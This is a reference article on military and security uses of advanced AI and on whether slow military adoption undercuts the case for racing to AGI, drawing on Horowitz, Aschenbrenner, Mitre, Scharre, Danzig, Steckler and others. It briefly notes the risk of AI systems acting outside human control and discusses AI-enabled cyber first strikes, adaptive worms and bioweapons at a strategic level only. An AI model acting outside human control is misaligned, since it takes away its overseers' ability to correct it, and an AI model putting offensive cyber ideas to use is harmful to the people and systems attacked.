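# Military and Security Uses of Advanced AI That Need Little New Hardware or Doctrine

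## Why slow military adoption is an argument against racing, and which uses might be exceptions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as the most competent humans. Laboratories in the United States and China are working towards it by developing frontier models, the most capable general AI models at any given date. Much of what armed forces and intelligence agencies do is cognitive work, so AGI seems militarily valuable. Some American officials and company heads therefore argue for racing, which means speeding up AI development mainly to get there before a rival, at some cost in caution. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), justifies racing on the grounds that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage".

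*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that AGI is feasible soon. The second is that a state that controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The third is that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and the fourth is that some other state is already racing or probably will. If all four hold, the choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

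Many scholars of military technology would question the second assumption. Its supporters reason that AGI brings economic and technological superiority, which then turns into military superiority. But armed forces have usually been slow to turn economic and technological advantages into military ones.

### The argument in steps

The slow-integration argument, as it bears on racing, has five premises and a conclusion.

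1. Racing costs something in safety, so it makes sense only if arriving first brings a large advantage.
2. A state gains militarily from AGI only once its forces and agencies use it effectively. Owning the model is not enough.
3. Effective use takes years, because an integration bottleneck (procurement, training, doctrine, organisation, production, official approval) stands between a working technology and its use.
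4. A rival will reach AGI, through its own research, imitation or theft, before those years are over.
5. The first state will therefore have little or no time in which its forces can make good use of AGI against a rival that has none.

Conclusion: reaching AGI first brings little early military advantage, and racing for it gains little.

Software-only uses of AI could undermine premise 3 in particular. These are military or security uses that need little new hardware, force structure or doctrine. Much of military history supports the premise as a generalisation about armies, but the argument needs it to hold for every important use. If one important use takes weeks to adopt and the others take years, the conclusion covers only the others.

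Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on historical work on technology to doubt that anyone could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point about civilian industries in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), arguing that even if AI systems reach some agreed threshold, industries will need many complementary innovations before they benefit. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who worked on new military capabilities in the Biden Pentagon, told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk that people who expect AGI to transform war tend to equate a technical breakthrough with government adoption.

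### Money and organisation

Horowitz's remark rests on his adoption-capacity theory, which he applied to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). According to the theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends on the cost of each unit of hardware and whether civilian buyers share the cost of development. An innovation spreads slowly if it disrupts what a force regards as its main task or threatens the status of its elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force.

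The aircraft carrier illustrates the second requirement. The British navy invented it in 1918, but the British were the best in the world at fighting with battleships and saw the carrier as a way to bring along planes to spot for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. Even after the right use was known, carrier warfare was hard to master. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and when Horowitz wrote, China's navy was only beginning to get good at it after twenty years.

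Adoption-capacity theory also gives a reason to expect exceptions. It predicts that militaries will adopt cheaper and less disruptive technologies faster, so software that helps an existing office do its existing job should be among the fastest military uses of AI to be adopted. Horowitz thought that Project Maven, a US programme to analyse drone video by algorithm, would be easier to adopt than most military AI because it takes nobody's status away and leaves the services working much as before. He contrasts it with the X-47B, a drone that could take off from carriers and land on them by itself, which the US military declined to put into production.

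Software also spreads to other countries more easily than hardware, and technology spreads faster when it has civilian buyers. Being first is worth less when rivals can adopt quickly, so a use that escapes premise 3 may run into premise 4. Horowitz allowed for two exceptions: the most valuable military AI might have no civilian counterpart to copy, or computing might cost so much that only the richest states could develop it. He was writing about narrow AI, built for one kind of task, and put AGI outside the article's scope, though he thought it unlikely that any country would get far enough ahead in AGI to lock in its position. Frontier models are not narrow, so his account of how technology spreads applies to them better than his forecasts do.

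### The example of electricity

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, draw a similar conclusion from economic history. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and delivers its full benefits only after other inventions and habits have changed to fit it. They expect it to affect military power broadly, after a delay, and partly indirectly, by making a country's industry more productive.

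Ding and Dafoe's test case is electricity. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900 and a patchy global network by 1914, but the German air force didn't get a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, largely because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, a new weapon with few other uses. The first modern submarines appeared around 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them by 1913.

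Russia also adopted the submarine, with boats close to the British standard, but it failed at electrification because it had no leading electrical companies and too few trained people. One of its two armies at Tannenberg in 1914 had only 25 telephones. The Germans listened in on Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a broad base of civilian engineers and industry matters more than having the invention or even the best researchers.

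If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep-learning advances of the early 2010s, its most consequential military effects might not come until around the 2050s. That date deserves little weight because it extrapolates from one case, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge. They also cite evidence that such technologies have been taking less time to produce benefits.

Electrification as a whole was slow, but some military uses came early. After the French used searchlights during the Prussian siege of Paris, other armies and navies quickly bought their own. Unlike radio, a searchlight could be added to a fort without changing who gave orders to whom. Ding and Dafoe expect the difficulty of adoption to vary across uses of AI. They also expect AI to matter more in cyberspace operations, intelligence, information operations, strategic decisions, communications and logistics than in weapons.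 These areas include most of the candidates for quick adoption, though Ding and Dafoe do not claim that the effects will come early.

The two accounts disagree about who benefits. Horowitz thinks that AI driven by civilian demand could spread fast and narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. Ding and Dafoe think that slow, difficult adoption favours countries with a deep industrial base. This disagreement matters less for racing than it seems to, because on either account the date of invention matters less than what a country does afterwards.

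The delay can also change. Horowitz told Schneider that moving 0.05% of the US defence budget to Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of cheap autonomous systems, took more than 40 briefings to Congress. Rules caused that delay, so changing them could shorten it. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model*, the US military's newest AI strategy sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The institute sees the contest with China as more about adoption than invention, and thinks the plan is most likely to fail at enforcement, since offices with reasons to resist may not comply. Premise 3 describes how institutions have behaved so far, and a government can try to speed them up without racing to AGI.

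### Five candidates

Five uses have the best claim to escape premise 3:

- Cyber operations, which means breaking into computers and acting through them, need machines that large states already own, the operators they already employ, and little doctrine beyond existing rules on who may order an attack.
- Intelligence analysis, or working out what collected information means, needs a model on a network cleared for secret material, and can otherwise keep its present analysts and reporting procedures.
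- Strategic planning needs hardly any hardware and a staff of ordinary size, with no new doctrine as long as the model advises and commanders decide.
- Weapons research needs computers and existing laboratory staff while the work is still design, but test sites, factories and eventually new doctrine once there is something to build.
- Influence operations, organised and usually covert attempts by a state to change what a foreign audience believes or does, need rented computing, online accounts and a small team, and several states have run them for years without AI.

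Of the five uses, weapons research is the weakest candidate for an exception, because only its first stage runs on software. The other four look cheap and undisruptive by Horowitz's two tests, so militaries could plausibly adopt them quickly, but that doesn't show they would have a quick effect.

### Measuring speed and time

AI often speeds up one part of a job and leaves the rest alone. Engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

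S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that is sped up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. If a five-hour journey includes two hours in the air and three on trains, in queues and waiting for luggage, a plane twice as fast gives p = 0.4 and s = 2, so S = 1/(0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25, and the journey takes four hours. Even an infinitely fast plane would leave the three hours on the ground. However large s becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), or about 1.67 here.

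The formula assumes that the other stages take as long as before and follow one another. It therefore underestimates the speedup when an AI system removes a stage altogether, and overestimates it when the system gives the next office more work than it can handle. It is still a fair first test of a supposed exception. A use passes only if p is close to 1, meaning that nearly all the time between wanting a result and having it is spent on work a model can do.

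A second yardstick is the usable window, a measure coined for this reference and not found in the literature. It is the time by which one state has a given AI capability before its rival, minus the time needed to put that capability to use. If the lead is a year, a use that takes three months to adopt leaves a window of nine months, while a technology that takes as long to absorb as radio took the US Navy leaves none.

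A country's lead in AI should be defined by a particular capability, because AGI may have no clear arrival date. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides US–China competition into four phases, including one when only one of the two states has AGI (CNAS 2026). It adds that the phases may blur if AGI emerges gradually and its emergence can't be observed.

The usable window doesn't account for the time the rival also needs to adopt the technology. If both sides need four years and the lead is one year, the window is nil, but the leader's forces will still be a year ahead, beginning in year four. A nil window therefore rules out an early advantage but not a later one, so premise 5 doesn't establish that being first is worthless. Defenders of the argument can answer that a rival with AGI has time to speed up its adoption and copy whatever the leader has learned.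 The rival may also be better at adoption. Horowitz worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs and that China, arriving later, will put them to use sooner.

### Three sizes of prize

"Advantage" can mean three different things. A useful gain makes a state better at something it already does, as when an agency translates intercepted messages in an hour instead of a week. It helps whether or not the rival has the same tool, so it needs no usable window. A large temporary gain lets a state do something important that its rival can neither match nor block, such as reading the rival's military communications. It does need a window, because it ends when the rival catches up. A decisive strategic advantage needs a window long enough to make the lead permanent.

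The gains these exceptions must offer to justify racing depend on what a government is racing for. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve the word "race" for competition over a decisive advantage. They argue that without such an advantage there is no finish line, and the loser can catch up. By that standard, even a series of large temporary gains would not justify racing unless together they amounted to domination. A government that expected a war soon might well consider temporary gains enough.

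AGI looks unlikely to give a state a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear state nor a perfect defence against its missiles. Nobody can rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon argues that even a state with a massive lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear peer.

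## The view that advantage can come before forces change

Some analysts think that a state could gain an advantage from advanced AI well before its armed forces had reorganised around it. They accept that most of a military changes slowly, but think a better model could improve results almost at once in a few activities, above all cyber operations. The main arguments come from Jim Mitre of RAND, an American public policy research organisation; Aschenbrenner; Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security; and Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton. The four disagree about how large the advantage would be and whether it justifies racing.

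### A million programmers at once

Mitre (2025) began *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, by asking what the US government would do if a leading AI company said that its next model could supply the equivalent of one million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers, "at the touch of a button".

His testimony draws on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. The first of their five problems is the "wonder weapon", a capability that appears suddenly and gives whoever has it first a significant, perhaps decisive, advantage. Their example is a tool so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyber defences that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase adapts a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate. Mitre's version would disable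 only the enemy's ability to hit back with a cyberattack, so the enemy might still have its missiles and aircraft. Mitre still thinks such a weapon could upset the military balance in important regions, spread to other states and speed up the technological race.

The second problem, by contrast, concerns the broad military effects of AGI, such as whether forces that hide can escape forces that search. Mitre applies Horowitz's point about adoption here. He accepts the slow-integration argument for most of military power but treats the wonder weapon as a separate possibility, where being first would matter. The remaining problems are amateurs building dangerous weapons, AI systems acting outside human control, and instability among states competing for AGI.

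### The Gulf War argument

Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* is about military power in general and starts with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. Dislodging an entrenched army normally takes three to five times its manpower, but the American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqis in troops, tanks and artillery. It won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years that included guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms, and better reconnaissance.

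Aschenbrenner then argues that AI could produce a lead of that size quickly. Superintelligence would mean billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and he expects them to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each calendar year would bring at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a state two or three years ahead in superintelligence would be 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. He thinks even a one-year lead might be enough. He also expects robot factories to give the leader overwhelming numbers of drones and missile interceptors.

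Unlike Fearon, he thinks the advantage would probably extend to nuclear powers. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the weapons, and missile defences would stop whatever was left.

Most of this needs more than software, since somebody has to build the drones, the interceptors and the factories. Aschenbrenner more tentatively suggests that an advantage could come sooner. If AI systems rapidly improve their successors, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from superintelligence, and merely having the first superintelligent systems, "even before being broadly deployed", might be decisive. His examples are hacking that shuts down the rival's armed forces, limited drone swarms that threaten its leaders with instant death, and new biological weapons. Only the hacking could work without a new physical weapon. He grants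 that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down, but argues that a decisive advantage does not require godlike advances.

### Why cyber operations might change first

Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, expects most military change to be slow. He thinks swarms of cooperating drones, for instance, will probably transform warfare over several decades. He makes an exception for cyber operations. In the summary of Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him in October 2025 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, logistics holds back physical warfare, whereas computer networks are AI's native environment and operations there already run at machine speed. A model that reads and writes code can act on a network directly, while a drone swarm needs airframes, batteries and people to move them to the front.

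Scharre illustrates the possible change with Conficker, an internet worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer). A task force of police, intelligence agencies and companies fought a succession of variants, all designed by people. He told Rodriguez that a capable reasoning model might make such changes itself, by working out what was happening on a network and then hiding or altering its behaviour. He thought models were not yet good enough at software engineering to do this, but was confident that they would improve.

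In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Danzig focuses more on what AI can already do. He says that it automates both the defence of software and attacks on it. He thinks whoever moves first has an advantage that is "significant but perishable", though people disagree about whether attack or defence will gain more in the long run. A state that gets the capability early can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them. It can also plant hidden weaknesses in an opponent's software and threaten to activate them as a deterrent. Both work best before the opponent has a comparable tool.

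None of this has to wait for AGI, a concept Danzig is sceptical of. He calls AI "spiky", meaning that it advances quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, so a military can gain a great deal from AI that is good at one task even if it is still poor at the rest. He thinks the Pentagon uses the prospect of AGI as a reason to delay. He saw similar reasoning in the 1990s when, as Under Secretary of the Navy, he wanted some troops vaccinated against anthrax. Some members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat, until Danzig brought in the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg to tell them that no such vaccine was coming.

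### The scarce-expert-labour argument

These arguments share the same basic reasoning. In some military and security work, the main limit on results is the number of people who can do it well, and each one takes years to train. A model that could do the same work would be expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so the supply of experts would depend on computing power. The organisations that employ the human experts already have targets, legal powers and chains of command, so they could give the copies work without first creating a new kind of force.

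The case for the first step is clearest in cyber operations. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of expert-level human capacity is the main reason such operations have not had strategic results. Scharre sees the same shortage among defenders, who have to search all the code for flaws. Aschenbrenner applies the idea to biology. He thinks it plausible that North Korea's biological weapons programme is limited mainly by what its small circle of top scientists can do, and he asks what would happen if millions of AI systems joined them. His example shows that the argument also applies to weak states, which often have the fewest experts and might gain a great deal from a stolen or freely available model.

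The same argument applies to the other uses that could be adopted quickly. Intelligence agencies intercept more material than their linguists and analysts can read, commanders have time to examine only a few plans, and influence operations need writers who know the foreign audience. In each case, a government could use AI to put more labour into an existing activity.

Adding labour can raise output even when no single job gets faster. Suppose a cyber unit has ten teams, and each needs ten weeks to get into a well-defended network. The unit can enter about fifty networks in a year. With forty more teams of equal skill, it could enter all fifty in ten weeks, although no single break-in would be quicker. Amdahl's law gives the time one job takes, so it does not cover this kind of gain. Officials may overlook it too. Teddy Collins, who helped write the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on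 AI and national security, told Danzig that people in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies often answered him by estimating that AI could make some well-defined process 30% faster within 18 months. Collins thought such answers left out the most important possibilities.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, at least for a rich state. Danzig points out that governments mostly run models that companies have already trained, which takes much less computing than training them.

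He is less satisfied with the organisations. The National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence, has extensive expertise, but it trains and promotes its people for intelligence work. Many serve two or three years at Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for cyber operations, and then go back. Uniformed officers rotate in the same way. Danzig thinks this has kept Cyber Command from developing its own career force, so the organisation that would direct a million artificial programmers exists but is less ready than the argument assumes.

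### How large an advantage, and whether to race

Only Aschenbrenner claims that the leader would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, and only he argues for racing. He argues that a lead brings safety as well as power, because two closely matched states would not dare to pause, whereas a state with a two-year lead could spend six months of it checking that its systems are under control. He doubts that a treaty would hold, because each side would gain so much by breaking it. He also expects China to steal the key algorithms or the finished model unless American laboratories improve their security. By his account, racing without better security could therefore leave the United States with no lead.

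Mitre thinks a decisive weapon might emerge, but he gives no odds and does not call for a race. He advises the government to look for possible routes to a wonder weapon, give military operators models to experiment with, and prepare for contingencies such as China getting ahead. He also warns that a state might attack pre-emptively if it believed its rival was close to such a weapon, even if that belief was false. A government that follows his advice to look for a wonder weapon may feed that belief. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a later talk by Mitre, records his warning that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. Predd is similarly uncommitted. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, which he co-wrote, recommends comparing rival strategies because nobody can know how AI will develop.

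Danzig argues that the first mover gains a large but temporary advantage. He expects contests over cybersecurity to continue with new weapons, and he doesn't think anyone will win them for good. He told ChinaTalk that if Chinese developers such as DeepSeek soon follow with comparable models, the advantage goes to whoever puts the models to use fastest, even if someone else invented them. He wants the US government to be second to nobody in superintelligence, but his call for haste is about adopting AI. He says the Defense Department has already had its wake-up call about AI and now needs to act on it.

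Scharre expects early adoption in cyber operations and sees serious dangers there, but he puts the least weight on having the best model. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he supposes that American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He estimates that the US military is five years, perhaps ten, behind the frontier in adopting AI, so a one-year lead "means nothing". On that estimate, the lead would be gone before the military could use it. But the estimate covers the military as a whole, and he gives no separate figure for cyber units. If those units could adopt a new model in two months, a one-year lead would give them ten months to use it before Chinese laboratories caught up.

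### The claims that need testing

The view that advantage can come before forces change depends on several claims about the world:

- AI systems can do the expert work reliably against real opponents, as well as in tests.
- Expert labour is the main limit on results. If access, information or official permission runs short first, extra copies will mostly wait.
- Many copies achieve much more than a few, and the organisation in charge can direct them and use what they produce.
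- A new model can reach the people who need it, on the networks where they work, within weeks or months.
- The extra output has a military or political effect large enough to matter, and the opponent cannot quickly repair the damage.
- The rival does not get an equivalent model, or use AI to strengthen its defences, before the leader has acted.

A useful gain could still occur if the last claim were false, but a large temporary gain requires all six to be true. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War argument also requires AI to speed up weapons production and training as well as research, because the coalition fought with weapons that factories had already built and soldiers had already learned to use.

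## The view that software has bottlenecks of its own

The case for an early advantage assumes that a new model can reach the people who need it within weeks or months, and that they will use it well. Some analysts doubt both assumptions. They accept that software needs no factory, but they think people and organisations are slow to rely on any new tool. If they are right, no military use of AI is an exception to the slow-integration argument, and the five candidates would just face fewer delays than drones do.

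### Eight barriers

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives the fullest account of those delays and groups them into eight barriers. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who now works at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, draws on his own service and on interviews with Pentagon officials, Ukrainian soldiers, defence companies and academics. His main example is the autonomous drone, which he considers one of the hardest military uses of AI to adopt.

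Some of his examples involve no advanced technology. The US Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013, tried out a six-event version in 2017 and made it official in 2022. Problems persisted, Congress got involved, and the Army replaced that version in June 2025, twelve years after work began.

Steckler says that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale, but still face technical limits, institutional inertia and difficulties with integration. He doesn't assess software against each of the eight barriers, so some of the judgments in the last column below are inferences from his cases.

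| Barrier | A case from hardware | For a software-only use |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the sensors and computers that good navigation needs | Shrinks |
| Cultural inertia | For a decade the Army treated drones as helpers for helicopter pilots | Shrinks |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one small attack drone | Remains |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an ageing drone | Remains, in another form |
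| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Mostly vanishes |
| Testing and evaluation | A helicopter drone first flew in 2013, but the Navy could not use it on operations until 2019 | Shrinks |
| Integration | Units received new drones with no guidance on how to use them | Remains |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Shrinks, unless the use does harm |

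### What is left without the hardware

Language models need computers but no motors or batteries, so the industrial barrier nearly disappears. Steckler reports that Ukraine's cloud services, data centres and front-line machines are already under strain as targeting and coordination use more AI. When he wrote, Congress had not approved the Pentagon's request for $4.2 billion for its own computing infrastructure, which would take years to build. Limited computing capacity is a serious constraint for a force that wants AI everywhere, but a few hundred analysts can share existing machines.

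Running the model in a data centre also removes limits on weight and power, but language models still make things up. Steckler notes that both military leaders and the AI laboratories have doubts about trusting them with high-stakes decisions. The military's own data is another problem. The manager of Project Linchpin, which supplies AI to Army programmes, said in 2024 that the data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. A language model probably needs fewer labels than a drone's vision system, but it can't use files that nobody has connected to it. Opponents will also try to mislead it, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt enemy data.

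Testing software is cheaper than testing aircraft because it needs no airfield and a failed test destroys nothing, but it is hard to make a test resemble a war. Software also faces less oversight as long as it harms nobody. A model can summarize intercepted messages without rules of engagement, for example, but someone must still approve an attack on a power station, however quickly the model prepared it.

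Giving analysts a language model doesn't close shipyards, so members of Congress have fewer jobs to protect from software than from drones. But politics could be more of an obstacle for software in one respect, because the best models come from a few companies whose staff and managers may object to military work. Google let its contract for Project Maven lapse after thousands of employees protested in 2018, and in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk on 27 February, and that less than 24 hours later US forces reportedly used its model Claude as they began operations in Iran. The dispute did not stop them from using a model they already had, though a longer one could keep them from getting the next version.

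That leaves bureaucracy, culture and integration. Software needs contracts and permission to run on official networks and handle the data there. Cultural resistance seems weaker in planning and intelligence analysis, where Steckler finds AI already in wide use, as Horowitz's theory would predict. He expects senior officers to be less willing to hand over decisions, especially in the field.

Steckler's best evidence that software has an integration problem comes from the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024. A defence official told him that the captain of a warship in action put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. Steckler blames the lack of doctrine and training. This is only one anecdote from an unnamed official, but the delay it describes had nothing to do with manufacturing.

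### Having a tool and using it well

Official adoption can also hide a failure to use a technology, so counting the units equipped with it can overstate its success. Starting in 2014, the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the Apaches could. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed because they had better ways to watch the enemy. The Army still kept the programme until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

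Narayanan and Kapoor put a similar gap at the centre of their general theory of AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes the invention of an AI method, the building of products with it, the decision by a person or firm to use those products, and the spread of that use through society. They argue that the last stage takes decades because it can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions change. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion", and note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. These figures show that access to AI can far exceed its use, but they are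 one to two years old and describe the general public, so they are weak evidence about a trained cyber unit today.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do serious harm. They cite a tool from the health software company Epic meant to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors having already suspected an infection. A warning system for an intelligence agency could go wrong in the same way if its training data included reports that analysts wrote after spotting the threat, so agencies have good reason to check such tools slowly.

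The history of electric factories suggests that even AI uses needing little new hardware or doctrine may bring only small gains unless the work around them changes. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Giving analysts a chatbot may be like putting an electric motor in a factory laid out for steam. It is quick because the rest of the work stays the same, but that also limits the gain. The Pentagon's AI strategy similarly says that becoming an "AI-first" force takes more than adding AI to existing workflows.

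If this holds for software-only uses, the ones a military can adopt quickly will bring useful but modest gains, and any large gain will require a slow reorganisation. The scarce-expert-labour argument is a possible reply, since extra labour can raise output without a reorganisation. But somebody has to assign that labour and check its work, and an office that has only run ten teams may not know how to run fifty.

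### How far the theory reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics", so their theory applies to armies only by analogy. They also concede in a note to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves recursively, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner expects.

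Their later work further weakens the analogy for cyber operations. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) says that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. This fits a criminal gang better than a state's cyber force, which has to deal with lawyers, superiors and a budget. Even so, two of the leading advocates of slow diffusion don't extend the idea to attacks. The essay also says that rival states can match the most capable models within months. This supports the slow-integration argument in a different way, because even a state that adopts a model quickly has little time to use its lead.

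Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point, thinks that military AI breaks the usual pattern altogether. A hospital or bank that adopts a bad tool risks lawsuits and lost customers. When a military adopts one, most of the harm falls on taxpayers and people on the battlefield, and secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing what went wrong. Militaries also have a reason to move early because they compete with other states. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic instead of choosing among them. In its AI strategy, the Pentagon says that "speed wins" and threatens the funding of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI.

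Sullivan makes a good case that militaries now buy and issue AI quickly. He doesn't show that they use it well, and the conditions he describes could make it harder to use AI well. An institution that seldom hears about its failures can keep a poor tool for years, as the Army did with the Shadow, and an order to use AI in every exercise may lead units to report successes they didn't have.

### Months or decades

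The most direct reply to this view is that it treats very different delays as alike. Every technology has bottlenecks, and a plausible lead could outlast a four-month delay but not a twenty-year one.

Most of the long delays described in the literature come from attempts to change a whole service. Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, writes that past military innovations took at least a decade to overcome resistance, so he wants the US Air Force to keep one general in charge of AI for six to ten years. His models include William Moffett, who ran the US Navy's aviation bureau for twelve years while carriers developed, and Hans von Seeckt, who spent six years on the ideas behind Germany's Blitzkrieg. Both were changing how large forces fought. For smaller problems, Sweeney imagines an engineer attached to a fighter squadron who writes tools for scheduling, briefings and fuel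 planning wherever the unit is free to act alone. Steckler thinks that wide adoption of drones means convincing hundreds of thousands of officers and sergeants. The head of a specialist cyber or intelligence office might have to convince only a few hundred people, many of whom already work with software all day.

A small office still depends on others. It may need another agency's data, a lawyer's opinion or a minister's signature, and its reports are useless if their recipients don't trust them. A small office can train its staff and change its routines faster, but its size does much less to speed up approvals from outside.

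An organisation faces some delays only once. Maven had been in development since 2017, so frontier models could be added to a platform that already had users, data and a place in the targeting process. Replacing one model with a better one should take far less time than building such a platform. An agency that already works with today's models would therefore be well placed to use the first AGI soon after it appeared. It would take longer if the AGI were so much more capable that the agency had to redesign its work around it, as factories had to be redesigned around electric power.

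Delays can also shrink under pressure. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and now it sometimes takes two weeks. If the United States fought a major war against an equally powerful opponent, Steckler expects that political obstacles would be among the first to fall, bureaucracy would speed up at the same time, and culture would change later. The hardest industrial shortages would last, but those barely affect software. He thinks integration would remain difficult however urgent the war, and the American record supports him. The Army and Marine Corps fought in Iraq and Afghanistan for several years before they began serious work on new counterinsurgency doctrine, even though that work did not depend on industrial production.

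To rule out an early advantage, defenders of this view need to show that the delays that remain for software are longer than any plausible lead. They need to show this for the fastest small unit as well as the average one, and in a crisis as well as in peacetime. Steckler's evidence falls short of that because the long delays he describes concern hardware or whole services, and he gives no estimate in months for a software tool in a specialist office. The length of delay they need to show depends on the lead. A four-month delay would use up a three-month lead, but it would leave twenty months of the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner hopes for.

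## The view that the gains are real but do not decide conflicts

Some political scientists think that even a military that used AGI quickly would not settle a conflict between great powers by doing so. They accept that AGI would bring real military gains, some of them early, but they expect a capable opponent to adapt and to keep the power to do terrible damage in return. If they are right, how fast a military can adopt a model matters less.

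### Opponents who adapt

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, considers how AGI might make better and faster decisions than people, and finds limits to both advantages.

Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose some of the time. Weisiger's example of a leader outwitting an equal is the German conquest of France in 1940, which worked because the Germans misled the French and British about where the main attack would come. If the Allied generals had understood sooner and moved forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. An AGI might have identified the best gamble, but it could not have removed the risk.

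Equipment losses also limit the gains from speed. In Ukraine both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple netting, and any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes an obvious target for the other. Weisiger concludes that an army using AGI would lose equipment quickly, so what it achieved would be limited by how fast it could replace that equipment. This is a good argument about drone swarms, but it barely applies to software-only uses, which have little equipment to lose.

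He thinks cyber operations are where AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin, but he doubts that even there it could leave an enemy defenceless. Critical systems can be air-gapped, meaning disconnected from outside networks, and he sees no reliable way for an AGI to get across the gap. He adds that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, although Russia has had every reason to use everything it has against Ukraine.

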